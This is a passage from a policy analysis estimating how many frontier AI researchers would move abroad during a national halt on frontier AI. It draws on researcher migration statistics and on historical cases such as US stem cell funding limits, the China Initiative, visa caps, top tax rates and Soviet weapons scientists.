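With h at one half and coding eight times faster, the researcher gets 1.8 times as much done. Even instant coding would only double the output. As k grows, the researcher spends nearly all their time choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean. A lab would then need fewer people, but those with the best judgement would matter more than they do now. Losing ten of them could hurt more than losing a hundred engineers does today.

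The weak point is that h may not stay constant. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from the same assessment that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year if the trend continued. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and OpenAI says that humans are still central to its research. If a halt began in early 2027, the few hundred people who can lead a frontier run would still be worth keeping in the country. An estimate for 2029 that assumed they were still scarce would be much less reliable.

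If know-how comes to sit mainly in models, one person with a copied file could take abroad what it now takes a whole team to carry. Visa rules wouldn't restrict the file, and its new owner could run as many copies as their chips allowed. Protecting weights and chips would then matter more than persuading researchers to stay. MacKenzie and Spinardi's hope that skills fade would also fail, because a stored model keeps its abilities even when no one uses it. The halting country could resume quickly if it lifted the halt, and so could anyone who had stolen a copy.

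A government that halted frontier AI would also have to decide what to do with the country's existing models. If companies kept selling access to them, they would be supplying foreign labs with research labour even if no researcher moved. The American bill's ban on possessing systems with "precursor" traits might end such sales. Foreign labs would then have to rely on their own models and on open ones, which no government can recall.

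## How much researchers move in ordinary times

In 2019, MacroPolo's sample of 675 NeurIPS authors included 100 people who had earned their first degree in China and were doing research at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the same 100 people in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries.

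A hundred people is a small sample. If they were a random draw from all such researchers, the 95% interval for the share who stayed runs from about 79% to 92%. Thirteen departures in six years works out at

1 − 0.87^(1/6) ≈ 2.3% a year

or anywhere from 1.3% to 3.9% at the two ends of the interval. Departures to China alone come to about 1.7% a year.

The true rate of movement is probably a little higher. Sheehan and Zhuang compared two dates, so anyone who left and came back between them counts as having stayed. If they also kept MacroPolo's rule of placing people by their employer's headquarters, someone who moved from Google's offices in California to its lab in Zurich would count as having stayed too.

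These years weren't entirely ordinary either. The pandemic closed borders, and at the end of 2025 the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30% of what it had been before. The travel limits presumably kept some people in the United States, while political tension pushed others to leave.

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work at companies, 40 are professors, and six are finishing doctorates or working as postdocs. More than half of the 41 are at seven large tech companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. So fewer than half of the group have jobs that a halt might end, and the 2.3% figure is weak evidence of whether those people leave more or less often than professors do.

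### What a few departures can do

The ten who went to China did unusually well there. Two founded startups, two took leadership roles at large tech companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, who earned his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and also worked at Facebook's and Google's AI labs. When his doctoral adviser told an Apple executive that Yang was going back to China, the executive replied that Yang could work in Apple's Beijing office, according to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg article. Yang founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company raised money at a valuation of $35 billion in the summer of 2026 and has since filed to list in Hong Kong. Its Kimi K3 is one of the strongest Chinese competitors to American models.

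A headcount gives Yang the same weight as each of the other 99 people. If he counted for as much as 50 of them, the 13 people who left would account for 62 of the group's 149 units, or 42%, instead of 13%. The weight of 50 is arbitrary, but any large weight would have a similar effect.

Yang's case is easy to overstate, though. Nobody could have given him that much weight in 2019, when he was one of 100 researchers with a paper at NeurIPS. We also don't know what would have happened if he had stayed in America. Chinese investors might have backed somebody else, and DeepSeek got close to the frontier with a mostly home-trained team. His best-known papers were public, so he mainly took back skill, contacts and a reputation that helped him raise money. A senior researcher who left a frontier lab today would also take the lab's secrets.

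Some evidence from other sciences suggests that people who return also improve their new colleagues' work. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, describes research on more than 600,000 papers in leading chemistry, physics and life science journals. The number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from abroad rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. After scientists in China first wrote a paper with one of these returnees, the quality of their own work, measured by citations, rose by about 8% in the same year and 15% three years later. That comparison used scientists who already had foreign co-authors, so the gain isn't just the benefit of working with someone abroad.

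The study doesn't cover AI, and the gains varied a lot by field, with weaker or no comparable effects in the life sciences. Still, the gains suggest that an estimate that counts only what a returnee can do alone will be too low, at least when the returnee joins a team that can learn from them.

### Why more returnees needn't mean more people leaving

The Economist's figures seem to show a much bigger shift than the follow-up of 100 people does. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad were back in China in 2019, and 28% in 2025.

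But these percentages describe the authors at two different conferences, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people. Take 100 foreign-educated Chinese authors in 2019, of whom 12 are already in China. If the other 88 go back at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, 10% over six years, another nine return and the total reaches 21. The 2019 group would therefore have gone from 12% to 21% without anybody leaving America at an unusual rate. (This ignores people who left China again, and assumes that Chinese researchers in Britain or Singapore return about as often as those in the United States.)

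Newer authors would account for the rest of the rise. If they made up half of the foreign-educated group in 2025, about 35% of them would have to be in China to bring the overall figure to 28%. If they made up nine-tenths, which is more plausible given how fast the conference has grown, 29% of them would have to be there. A doctoral student at the University of Texas had a similar impression, telling KrASIA that about 30% of the AI researchers around them return to China and 70% stay.

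Even the 28% may be too high for foreign-educated Chinese researchers as a whole, because the count may leave out those who join secretive American labs.

The two results are consistent if most people decide where to live around the time they finish their studies. New graduates may well go home, but people who have settled into American jobs seldom do. This is mildly reassuring for a halt, because the people who move most readily have had the least time to acquire frontier know-how. It would be less reassuring if the halt made experienced staff look for work again, since they would then face the same choice as new graduates.

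The Hoover Institution found that among researchers on DeepSeek's papers who had trained in the United States, the length of their American stay did not meaningfully predict whether they returned. This seems to suggest that long stays don't make a return less likely, but the sample includes only people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers. Testing the idea would also require data on people who stayed in America for 20 years and never had anything to do with DeepSeek.

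### How many foreign graduates stay

A *stay rate* is the share of a country's foreign graduates who remain there. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined the roughly 178,000 foreigners who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015. In February 2017, about 77% of them were still living in the United States. The stay rate was 90% for Chinese citizens, 87% for Indians and 66% for everyone else.

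The newest official figures, for February 2023, come from *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), a table by NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency. It shows that 73% of foreign science and engineering graduates were still in the United States about five years after their doctorates, as were 68% of an earlier group after about ten years. In computer and mathematical sciences, the rates were 75% after about five years and 76% after about ten.

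For Chinese graduates across all sciences, the five-year stay rate fell from 88% in the previous NCSES edition to 83% in this one, while the ten-year rate rose from 81% to 85%. These two editions therefore don't show a general exodus, although the five-year rate is down from more than 90% in the early 2000s.

Graduates from several American allies leave the United States much more often than Chinese graduates. After five years, 50% of South Koreans, 41% of Canadians and 37% of Europeans had left, compared with 17% of Chinese and 3% of Iranians. If nationality has a similar effect on AI lab staff, many of those who left during an American halt would go to countries that might be willing to join it.

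These stay rates come from a survey that samples about a tenth of graduates, roughly 65% of whom respond. Graduates who live abroad are less likely to answer, so the true rates may be lower. Partly for this reason, *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces graduates through their publications instead. It starts with about 800,000 people who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 1980 and 2019, and uses machine learning to match them to later papers. The main analysis covers the 528,434 graduates with at least five matched papers. In the best-performing version of the method, a graduate counts as having left if most of their papers carry a foreign address for two years in a row.

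By this measure, about 10% leave within five years, 20% within ten and 25% within fifteen. That is about 2% a year for the first decade and 1.3% a year for the next five. The rates have been stable for decades, except that they change with the foreign share of graduates.

Shvadron and colleagues checked the method against career histories that researchers had entered themselves. About 15% of the moves it detected hadn't happened, and it missed about 20% of real moves. These errors nearly cancel out in the total number of moves.

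Between 20% and 30% of people who earned AI-related doctorates from 2000 to 2009 left within fifteen years. They graduated long before companies offered AI researchers millions of dollars to stay or move, so the figure is a weak guide to what someone who graduated in 2024 will do.

The study's rate of leaving is also higher than the survey's. Its figure of 20% after ten years is a share of all graduates, including Americans, and foreigners make up only 40–45% of the total. If every leaver were foreign, nearly half of the foreign graduates would have left within ten years, compared with 32% in the survey. Some of the leavers are American, which explains part of the difference. The five-paper minimum probably explains more of it, because it favours academics, who often change countries to find a post, and excludes many people who joined American companies and stopped publishing. The survey's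 figure is probably closer to the truth for AI lab staff, even if it is a little too low.

The next table converts the main results to annual rates, assuming that the same share of those remaining leaves each year.

| Group in the United States | Source | Years | Share gone | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors | Sheehan and Zhuang | 6 | 13% | 2.3% |
| All science and engineering doctorates | Shvadron and colleagues | 5 | 10% | 2.1% |
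| All science and engineering doctorates | Shvadron and colleagues | 15 | 25% | 1.9% |
| Chinese doctorates, all sciences | NCSES | 5 | 17% | 3.7% |
| Chinese doctorates, all sciences | NCSES | 10 | 15% | 1.6% |
| Foreign doctorates, computing and mathematics | NCSES | 5 | 25% | 5.6% |
| Foreign doctorates, computing and mathematics | NCSES | 10 | 24% | 2.7% |

A reasonable baseline is that 2–3% of established researchers move to another country each year, as do 4–6% of foreigners who have recently finished a doctorate in computing. Even the lower rate isn't negligible for a lab with secrets. At 2.3%, a lab with 500 researchers would lose about 12 to other countries each year. If each knew a random 5% of the lab's secrets, as assumed earlier, and all 12 joined the same foreign lab, together they would bring it 46% of those secrets. In practice they would go to different places. Among the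 2015–19 graduates who left, only about half went to Asia, and 40% of those who moved to East or South Asia went to China.

Graduates who leave are slightly less productive on average than those who stay. Shvadron and colleagues found that in their first five years, stayers had 2.5% more publications and 3.7% more scientific citations per publication. This may be because better scientists stay or because working in America helps them. Either way, the difference is far too small to cancel out the effect of one person like Yang.

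A move also changes who uses a scientist's published work. Patent owners in the destination country make about 2% of the world's patent citations to papers written before the move and 10% of those to papers written after it. The American share falls from 70% to 50%. Both sets of papers were open to anyone, so personal contact apparently affects who uses published knowledge. American patent owners still cite the later papers more than patent owners in the destination country do, though a halt would prevent such use in frontier AI.

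### The 89% fall in arrivals

The net flow of AI researchers and developers to America, meaning arrivals minus departures, has fallen 89% since 2017 and 80% in the last year alone, according to a Stanford HAI chart based on Zeki's career records. Stanford HAI describes this as a fall in the number moving to America, but net flow can also fall because more people leave.

A net flow can fall sharply while arrivals barely change. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in one year and 700 leave, for a net gain of 300. The next year 900 arrive and 870 leave, for a net gain of 30. The net gain has fallen by 90%, but arrivals by only 10%. Stanford HAI's chart doesn't separate arrivals from departures, so the 89% drop could come from fewer people arriving, more people leaving or both.

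The numbers are also smaller than the headline suggests. The American net inflow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. These are 12-month averages, almost certainly in people per month, because every country's 2025 value is a whole number divided by 12 (India's −16.92 is −203/12). If so, the United States gained about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025, the latter equal to 0.14% of the 220,520 AI authors and inventors Zeki places there.

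Part of the recent fall may come from out-of-date profiles. Stanford HAI notes that Zeki leaves people in their last known country until new information appears. Missing moves in both directions bring the measured net flow closer to zero, especially in the latest year. The 80% fall in a single year could shrink once the profiles are updated.

Zeki's own report for 2025 describes the result more accurately. According to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*, the report covers around 800,000 people in 115 countries and finds that the United States has reached a "break even" point, where as many top AI people leave as arrive. The report comes from the same company, so it doesn't independently confirm the trend.

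Both datasets exclude China, so they may omit all moves between China and the United States. This gap is serious because, by the Carnegie Endowment's count, China trained about 36% of the NeurIPS authors working in the United States in 2025, up from 32% in 2022.

Sheehan and Zhuang report that 56% of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. That share was about 32% in 2022 and 21% in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's data. The United States now gets a much smaller fraction of China's top graduates. But China produces so many more of them that their number in America has still grown, by about 80% since 2022 if the number of authors grew in line with the number of papers. The number of researchers from other countries grew more slowly, so the Chinese-trained share of researchers in America rose.

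The conference counts also lag behind arrivals, because many of the Chinese-trained authors at the 2025 conference must have come to America years earlier to start doctorates. If arrivals collapsed in 2025, the counts might not show it until around 2030. With fewer arrivals, an American halt would gradually cover fewer of the world's top researchers, because more of them would already be working elsewhere when the halt began.

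### Moves to ByteDance and Tencent

Well-known returnees get far more attention than annual rates do. The most important recent one for this estimate is Yao Shunyu, a top OpenAI researcher who moved to the Chinese tech company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. Unlike Yang, Yao went to China from a frontier lab, so the move could have transferred unpublished know-how as well as general skill. KrASIA reports the move but not what Yao had worked on.

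Other accounts are useful mainly for the reasons people give for moving or considering it. According to 凤凰网, a researcher who studied at MIT and then joined the Chinese lab Z.ai said on a podcast that he went back for his wife. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told KrASIA that frontier AI work was possible in China too. A halt in America wouldn't change the researcher's family reason, but it would greatly strengthen the student's reason, because China would then offer frontier work that America didn't, unless China had also halted.

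Chinese companies are trying to hire such people. At NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego, ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou all had recruiting booths. But not everyone ByteDance hired there can be assumed to have returned to China, since some may work in its San Jose or Seattle offices.

The large numbers in news coverage mostly cover students in general, not AI researchers. 凤凰网 supports its headline about AI talent going home in droves with figures from China's education ministry for all Chinese students: 570,600 went abroad in 2025 and 535,600 came back. These figures are compatible with an 83% stay rate for Chinese scientists who earn American doctorates, because those scientists are a tiny part of the total.

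ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) gives figures for AI specialists, but they cover moves between companies. Nearly 70 technical staff left Seed, ByteDance's large-model team, over the past year. Roughly 30 of them joined Tencent, including Feng Jiashi, who led Seed's research on visual models and now heads Tencent's team for models that handle several kinds of data. ChinaTechNews got the figures from two Chinese outlets. They don't include Seed's headcount, so the departure rate is unknown, but 70 departures would be 7% of a team of 1,000 or 3.5% of a team of 2,000.

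Either rate would be higher than the 2.3% a year at which Chinese-trained researchers left American institutions, a figure that excludes people who changed jobs within America. Pay for the most sought-after specialists in China has reached 20 million yuan a year, about $2.8 million, and some of them can earn that much without relocating. A halt that bound only certain companies would leave their staff free to change employers without relocating, which is easier than moving away.

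## What happened when governments restricted research or researchers

No country has halted frontier AI, so any estimate of how many researchers would leave has to rely on other cases. The nearest are American limits on stem cell funding, the China Initiative, caps on work visas, changes in top tax rates, and the collapse of Soviet weapons science. Each suddenly gave skilled people a reason to work elsewhere. None is very similar to a halt, but each differs from it in its own way.

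### Stem cell research after 2001

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists usually destroyed an embryo to obtain them. Federal grants could still pay for work on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. The policy placed no limits on private, state or local money, so the research stayed legal.

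Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect on American output. They took 16 founding papers in the field and counted the later papers that cited them, separately for American and foreign scientists. For comparison they used RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered that field in the same year, 1998, and the policy didn't affect it. In simplified form, their measure is

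(US growth ÷ foreign growth in stem cells) / (US growth ÷ foreign growth in RNA interference)

Suppose American stem cell papers doubled while foreign ones quadrupled, and RNA interference papers tripled everywhere. The result would be 0.5, meaning American stem cell research was at half its expected level.

The actual shortfall averaged 35–40%. It was worst in 2002 and 2003, at about 59%, and shrank to about 29% in 2004–07. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, probably because they could raise private money. Harvard's stem cell institute had about $50 million in donor support by 2006 and kept its embryonic work physically separate from anything federally funded. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. Many scientists evidently managed to continue without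 emigrating.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect. By their count, the United States had 34% of human embryonic stem cell papers up to 2010, compared with 29% of other stem cell papers and 34% of papers on RNA interference. They covered more years than Furman and colleagues, including a period when several states were funding the work. They also credited a paper to every country with an author on it, so a paper still counted towards the American total if, for example, its American author did the restricted part of the project with an Israeli lab. The results of both studies are consistent with a sharp early drop followed by a recovery.

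Countries that restricted the research itself are a closer match to a halt on frontier AI. Vakili and colleagues put ten countries in this group, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy. These countries typically banned research on human embryonic stem cells but allowed it on other stem cells. They produced 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells and 28% of papers on other stem cells, so their output in the restricted field was about 60% lower than their share of other stem cell research would suggest.

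That 60% isn't an emigration rate. Most of these scientists probably worked on adult or animal stem cells instead, which needed similar skills and remained legal. An AI halt might leave researchers a similar option, depending on how much it banned besides large training runs.

### Whether stem cell scientists moved

*Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports a survey of American stem cell scientists from autumn 2005, which received 365 usable replies, a response rate of 35%. Among those who ran their own labs, 34% thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% in a similar survey of other biomedical scientists.

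The 13-point gap includes moves within the United States, and some of it may not be due to policy. For example, 35% of stem cell lab heads were born abroad, compared with 20% in the other fields. But Levine also found a difference between American states. Stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws rated their likelihood of leaving 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, with age, tenure, birthplace and education held constant.

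Stem cell lab heads were 5.3 times as likely as other biomedical lab heads to have received a job offer from abroad in the previous year, according to extracts from Levine's results in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). An estimated 12% had at least one foreign and one domestic offer. The multiple is uncertain because there were "too few international offers" for firm conclusions, according to the study as quoted in BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?*

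Offers to work abroad don't always lead to moves. The addresses on published papers show a brief rise in moves abroad in 2003 among American scientists who worked with human embryonic stem cells, but no statistically significant lasting increase.

Part of the reason is that stem cell scientists could move to another state instead of leaving the country. California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004, and about a third of the job offers they reported were in that state. In Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush*, Levine said most scientists would rather stay in the country if they had the choice. A national halt on frontier AI would apply in every state, so the stem cell figures probably underestimate how readily AI researchers would move abroad.

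Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist, left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in 2001. He had decided to go before Bush announced the policy, because political uncertainty was threatening his research. AI researchers might likewise start leaving while a legislature was still debating a halt, and a count that began when the law took effect would miss them.

When asked what would matter most in attracting them to a new institution, 37% of lab heads in the survey chose the strength of the network of collaborators, and only 15% chose state funding for stem cell research. If AI researchers are similar, one well-staffed lab abroad would attract more of them than several new, well-funded ones.

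Background also affects where scientists are willing to go. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, a later study, found that permissive rules made a country more attractive to people in the field. China appealed to American scientists in many biomedical fields, but mostly to those of Chinese descent. An American frontier AI researcher with no ties to China might therefore consider London but not Beijing.

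### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. In practice it mostly pursued university scientists of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that about 150 academics were under open investigation and two dozen faced criminal charges. The department dropped the programme's name in early 2022.

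The Initiative did not ban any research, and the people it frightened could legally continue their work. It resembles a halt in that it made a group of researchers fear prosecution for things they had previously done without much thought.

Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published version of the study, reports that departures of scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States increased by 75% after the Initiative began. In 2010, 900 of these scientists left, compared with 2,621 in 2021. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67% over the same period. Annual departures to those destinations grew from about 430 to 1,760, and departures to other countries grew from about 470 to 860.

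The 75% increase overstates the Initiative's effect, because departures were already rising. If it compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 people left in 2018, and departures had been growing by 6.6% a year since 2010. At that rate, about 1,800 people would have left in 2021 without the Initiative. The actual number was 44% higher. The pandemic and a rise in anti-Asian hostility came in the same years, so even the 44% can't all be attributed to the Initiative.

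The counting method makes the departure dates somewhat uncertain. In *Data for "Caught in the Crossfire"*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) searched publication records for 832 common Chinese surnames and looked for people whose first paper came from an American institution and whose later papers came only from abroad. They dated each departure by the person's first paper after their last one with an American address, so somebody who moved in 2018 could be counted as leaving in 2019 or 2020. The method also leaves out anyone who had published in China before coming to America.

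These figures count the people who left, but there is no matching count of those who could have left. Xie and colleagues say only that the number who have returned to China is very small relative to the whole population. We can estimate a rough rate by applying the increase to the rate at which Chinese-trained AI researchers left American institutions between 2019 and 2025, which was 2.3% a year. A 44% increase would make it 3.3% a year, and a 75% increase would make it 4%. Both results are probably a little high, because the 2.3% already includes some of the Initiative's years.

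Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers warn that it probably exaggerates the harm, since people with a grievance had more reason to respond. But even if the 61% is right, and 4% leave each year, only about one in fifteen of those who have thought about leaving goes in a given year. Surveys taken after a country announced an AI halt would probably produce similarly alarming numbers, and they would be a poor forecast of emigration.

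Junior faculty were more likely than senior faculty to consider moving abroad. Some well-known people did leave, including Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who directed an AI research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. He announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and later headed Peking University's AI institute. It isn't clear how much the Initiative influenced his decision, because China was also offering scientists money, staff and prestige.

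The pressure seems to have affected most researchers' work more than where they lived. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined a related set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It compared about 35,000 life scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China with about 78,000 who had collaborated only with people in other foreign countries. After 2018, the first group's medical and life science papers fell by about 2% relative to the second group's, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%. The study found only suggestive evidence that more of the first group emigrated.

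### Visa limits and jobs that moved abroad

In the stem cell and China Initiative cases, researchers had to decide whether to move to where they could continue their work. Limits on H-1B visas instead led companies to move jobs abroad, to where the workers were.

The American government tightened the cap on visas for skilled workers in 2004. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) combined visa records with data on the foreign operations of American multinationals. For every visa the government refused, the companies hired 0.4 people abroad on average, and the most international companies hired 0.9. *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a digest of the study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that companies dependent on skilled foreigners increased employment at their foreign affiliates 27% more than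 less dependent companies did.

These ratios don't measure how many workers leave a country. A company that lost 100 visas and hired 90 people in Toronto may have hired none of the original 100. The work was also legal in the United States. Visa limits therefore affect an employer much as a halt would, by preventing it from using certain people at a certain site, but they hardly resemble a halt for a researcher already in the country.

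A halt that applied only to American territory would give companies a much stronger reason to expand abroad. If a lab had 1,000 frontier researchers in California and created foreign jobs at the rates Glennon found, it would add 400 to 900 jobs abroad. This estimate is a big stretch, because Glennon studied companies that lost a fraction of their new hires, not their main research site. A lab also couldn't quickly find several hundred people with the right experience outside America, so it would probably try to transfer its existing staff, who could then move with their colleagues and keep the same employer.

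The difference between 0.4 and 0.9 suggests that companies with established foreign offices, such as Google, would respond most, if the halt let them pay for the work abroad.

### Taxes and top inventors

Tax changes provide the best evidence on how differently citizens and foreigners respond when a country becomes a less attractive place to work, although such changes don't prohibit anything. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) follows inventors from 1977 onwards through American and European patent records, focusing on "superstars", the top 1% by the number and value of their patents. A change in the top tax rate affects very high earners much more than other inventors, so comparing the two groups helps to separate the effect of tax from other changes in a country.

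They express the result as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of inventors for each 1% change in the share of income they keep after tax. It was about 0.03 for citizens and about 1 for foreigners. The new number of inventors is

old number × (share kept after the change ÷ share kept before)^elasticity

If the top tax rate rises from 40% to 50%, inventors keep 50% of their top earnings instead of 60%. The number of foreign superstar inventors falls by about 17%, and the number of superstar inventors who are citizens falls by about 0.5%.

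Most people have family, friends and a language tying them to their own country, while foreign inventors have already shown they are willing to move. Part of the remaining gap comes from the difference in group size. If a country has 1,000 inventors who are citizens and 50 who are foreigners, and 20 people leave from each group, it loses 2% of the citizens and 40% of the foreigners. The elasticity for foreigners also counts both those who leave when taxes go up and those who never come.

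The estimate for foreigners depends on the comparison group of inventors. A Cato Institute research brief gives values of 0.63, 0.85 and 1.04, the highest from a comparison with inventors outside the top 25%. The estimates for citizens hardly vary, at 0.02 or 0.03.

Suppose a halt made frontier work illegal, and researchers who stayed earned half as much as before. The number of citizen researchers, with an elasticity of 0.03, would fall by about 2%, and the number of foreign researchers would fall by 35–51%. This calculation applies the formula to a far larger change in pay than the modest tax changes behind it, and it accounts only for money. Some researchers would stay for less pay because they agreed with the halt, and others would leave without a raise because they were unwilling to stop their work.

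A researcher's employer also affects how readily they move. Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors at multinational companies were more likely to take advantage of tax differences, but that those whose company did much of its research in one country were less sensitive to that country's taxes. By analogy, Google's researchers would be easier to tempt abroad than Anthropic's, at least if the halt left Google's foreign labs open.

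### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons faced late wages, low pay or unemployment. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran and North Korea, so they paid for civilian research to keep the scientists occupied. This case resembles a halt more closely than the tax case does, because many of these scientists lost the work they had trained for, and their skills were dangerous and had little civilian use.

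The best evidence on Russian scientists' intentions is a 2003 survey by Deborah Ball, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. Of the 602 physicists, chemists and biologists surveyed, 20% said they would consider a one-year job in Iraq, Iran, Syria or North Korea. Ball and Gerber found in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* that scientists with Western grants were less willing to consider such work. This doesn't prove that the grants changed their minds, since the money may have gone to people who already had Western contacts and better prospects.

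The 20% could be higher or lower than the share of AI researchers who would consider moving during a halt. Saying yes to a survey doesn't commit anyone to moving, and some of the scientists who answered had probably never worked on weapons. But the question named four countries where few Russians would have wanted to live. Many more might have considered a job in Germany or Canada, and an AI researcher leaving America could choose among countries like those if they stayed outside the halt.

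There is no reliable count of the weapons scientists who went abroad. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Pentagon adviser as saying that about 300 people from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries suspected of developing such weapons. Vyacheslav Danilenko, who spent three decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute, is suspected of helping Iran's nuclear programme. *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (The Diplomat, 2011) reports that he denies this and says his work at the institute had nothing to do with weapons.

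Scientists who were willing to move also had to find someone to hire them. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet bioweapons institute, wrote in a memoir that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. He made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a small Russian republic, and reportedly heard nothing back. Other labs would be more eager to hire someone leaving a frontier AI lab, but only a few have enough chips to make full use of that person's skills.

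By the late 1990s the concern had shifted from scientists emigrating to scientists teaching foreigners at home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a growing number of foreign specialists training in weapons and missile technology at institutes in the former Soviet states. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The instructors didn't have to emigrate to share their expertise, so a count of emigrants would not have included them. AI researchers could share theirs from home more easily, by advising a foreign lab over a video call.

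### A low, middle and high rate of leaving

The table rates each case on four features that affect how many people leave, with an American halt in the last row for comparison. The entries for pay and equipment are rough judgements.

| Case | Was the work legal at home? | Pay gap in favour of leaving | Equipment needed abroad | Share of foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell limits | Yes, but without federal money for new cell lines | Small | A normal biology lab | Moderate: 35% of lab heads were born abroad |
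| China Initiative | Yes, but with a risk of investigation | Moderate for those with Chinese offers | Varied by field | High, though many were US citizens |
| H-1B limits | Yes, but the worker couldn't enter | Usually none | Mostly an office and computers | All |
| Top tax rates | Yes | Small to moderate | Varied by employer | Low in most countries |
| Soviet collapse | Mostly, but the money ran out | Large | A state weapons programme | Very low |
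| American halt on frontier AI | No | Probably large | Thousands of specialised chips | Perhaps half |

No government in the five cases made the work itself illegal nationwide, so a halt would give researchers a stronger push to leave. Foreign nationals are also more common among AI researchers in the United States than in most of the groups in these cases. Both differences suggest that a larger share would leave. However, frontier work requires chips, so emigrants could do it in only a few places, which would reduce the number who leave.

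Since citizens and foreigners respond so differently, it makes sense to estimate them separately and combine the results:

rate of leaving = f × share of foreigners who leave + (1 − f) × share of citizens who leave

Here f is the foreign share of frontier researchers. About two-thirds of NeurIPS authors working in the United States earned their first degree abroad, but some have become citizens, so one half is a reasonable guess for f.

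The rates count people who move abroad and continue frontier work there during the first two years of the halt. By the end of that period, a halted lab's secrets would have lost most of their value, even to a rival that started two years behind. The rates assume that people expect the halt to last several years, that at least one country with a capable lab stays open, and that the halting government neither stops researchers from leaving nor pays them to stay.

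| Estimate | Foreigners who leave | Citizens who leave | All researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Middle | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| High | 50% | 10% | 30% |

The low estimate assumes that foreigners leave at 4% a year, the higher of the two rates derived from the China Initiative, and that citizens leave at 1% a year. These rates would fit a halt that most researchers accepted or expected to be short, at a time when there were few good jobs abroad. The overall rate is close to the ordinary 2–3% a year, which is also roughly what the stem cell case suggests.

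The 50% in the high estimate comes from the tax formula with pay cut in half. The 10% for citizens is half the share of Russian scientists who would consider working in one of the four named countries. A higher figure would be possible if a foreign government offered a whole team jobs, visas and chips on the day the halt began.

The middle estimate uses half of the 50% because the tax figure includes people who never arrive as well as those who leave, and because many moves would take longer than two years. The 5% for citizens is higher than the 2% from the tax formula because a halt would take away their work as well as some of their pay. The result depends a good deal on f, the share of frontier researchers who are foreign. The middle rate would be 12% if f were one-third and 18% if it were two-thirds.

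If China halted frontier AI, f would be much smaller, since 97% of the NeurIPS authors working in China took their first degree there. With f at 3%, the same assumptions give rates of about 2%, 6% and 11%. These rates may be too low, because Chinese citizens with foreign doctorates could probably leave more easily than those who had never lived abroad.

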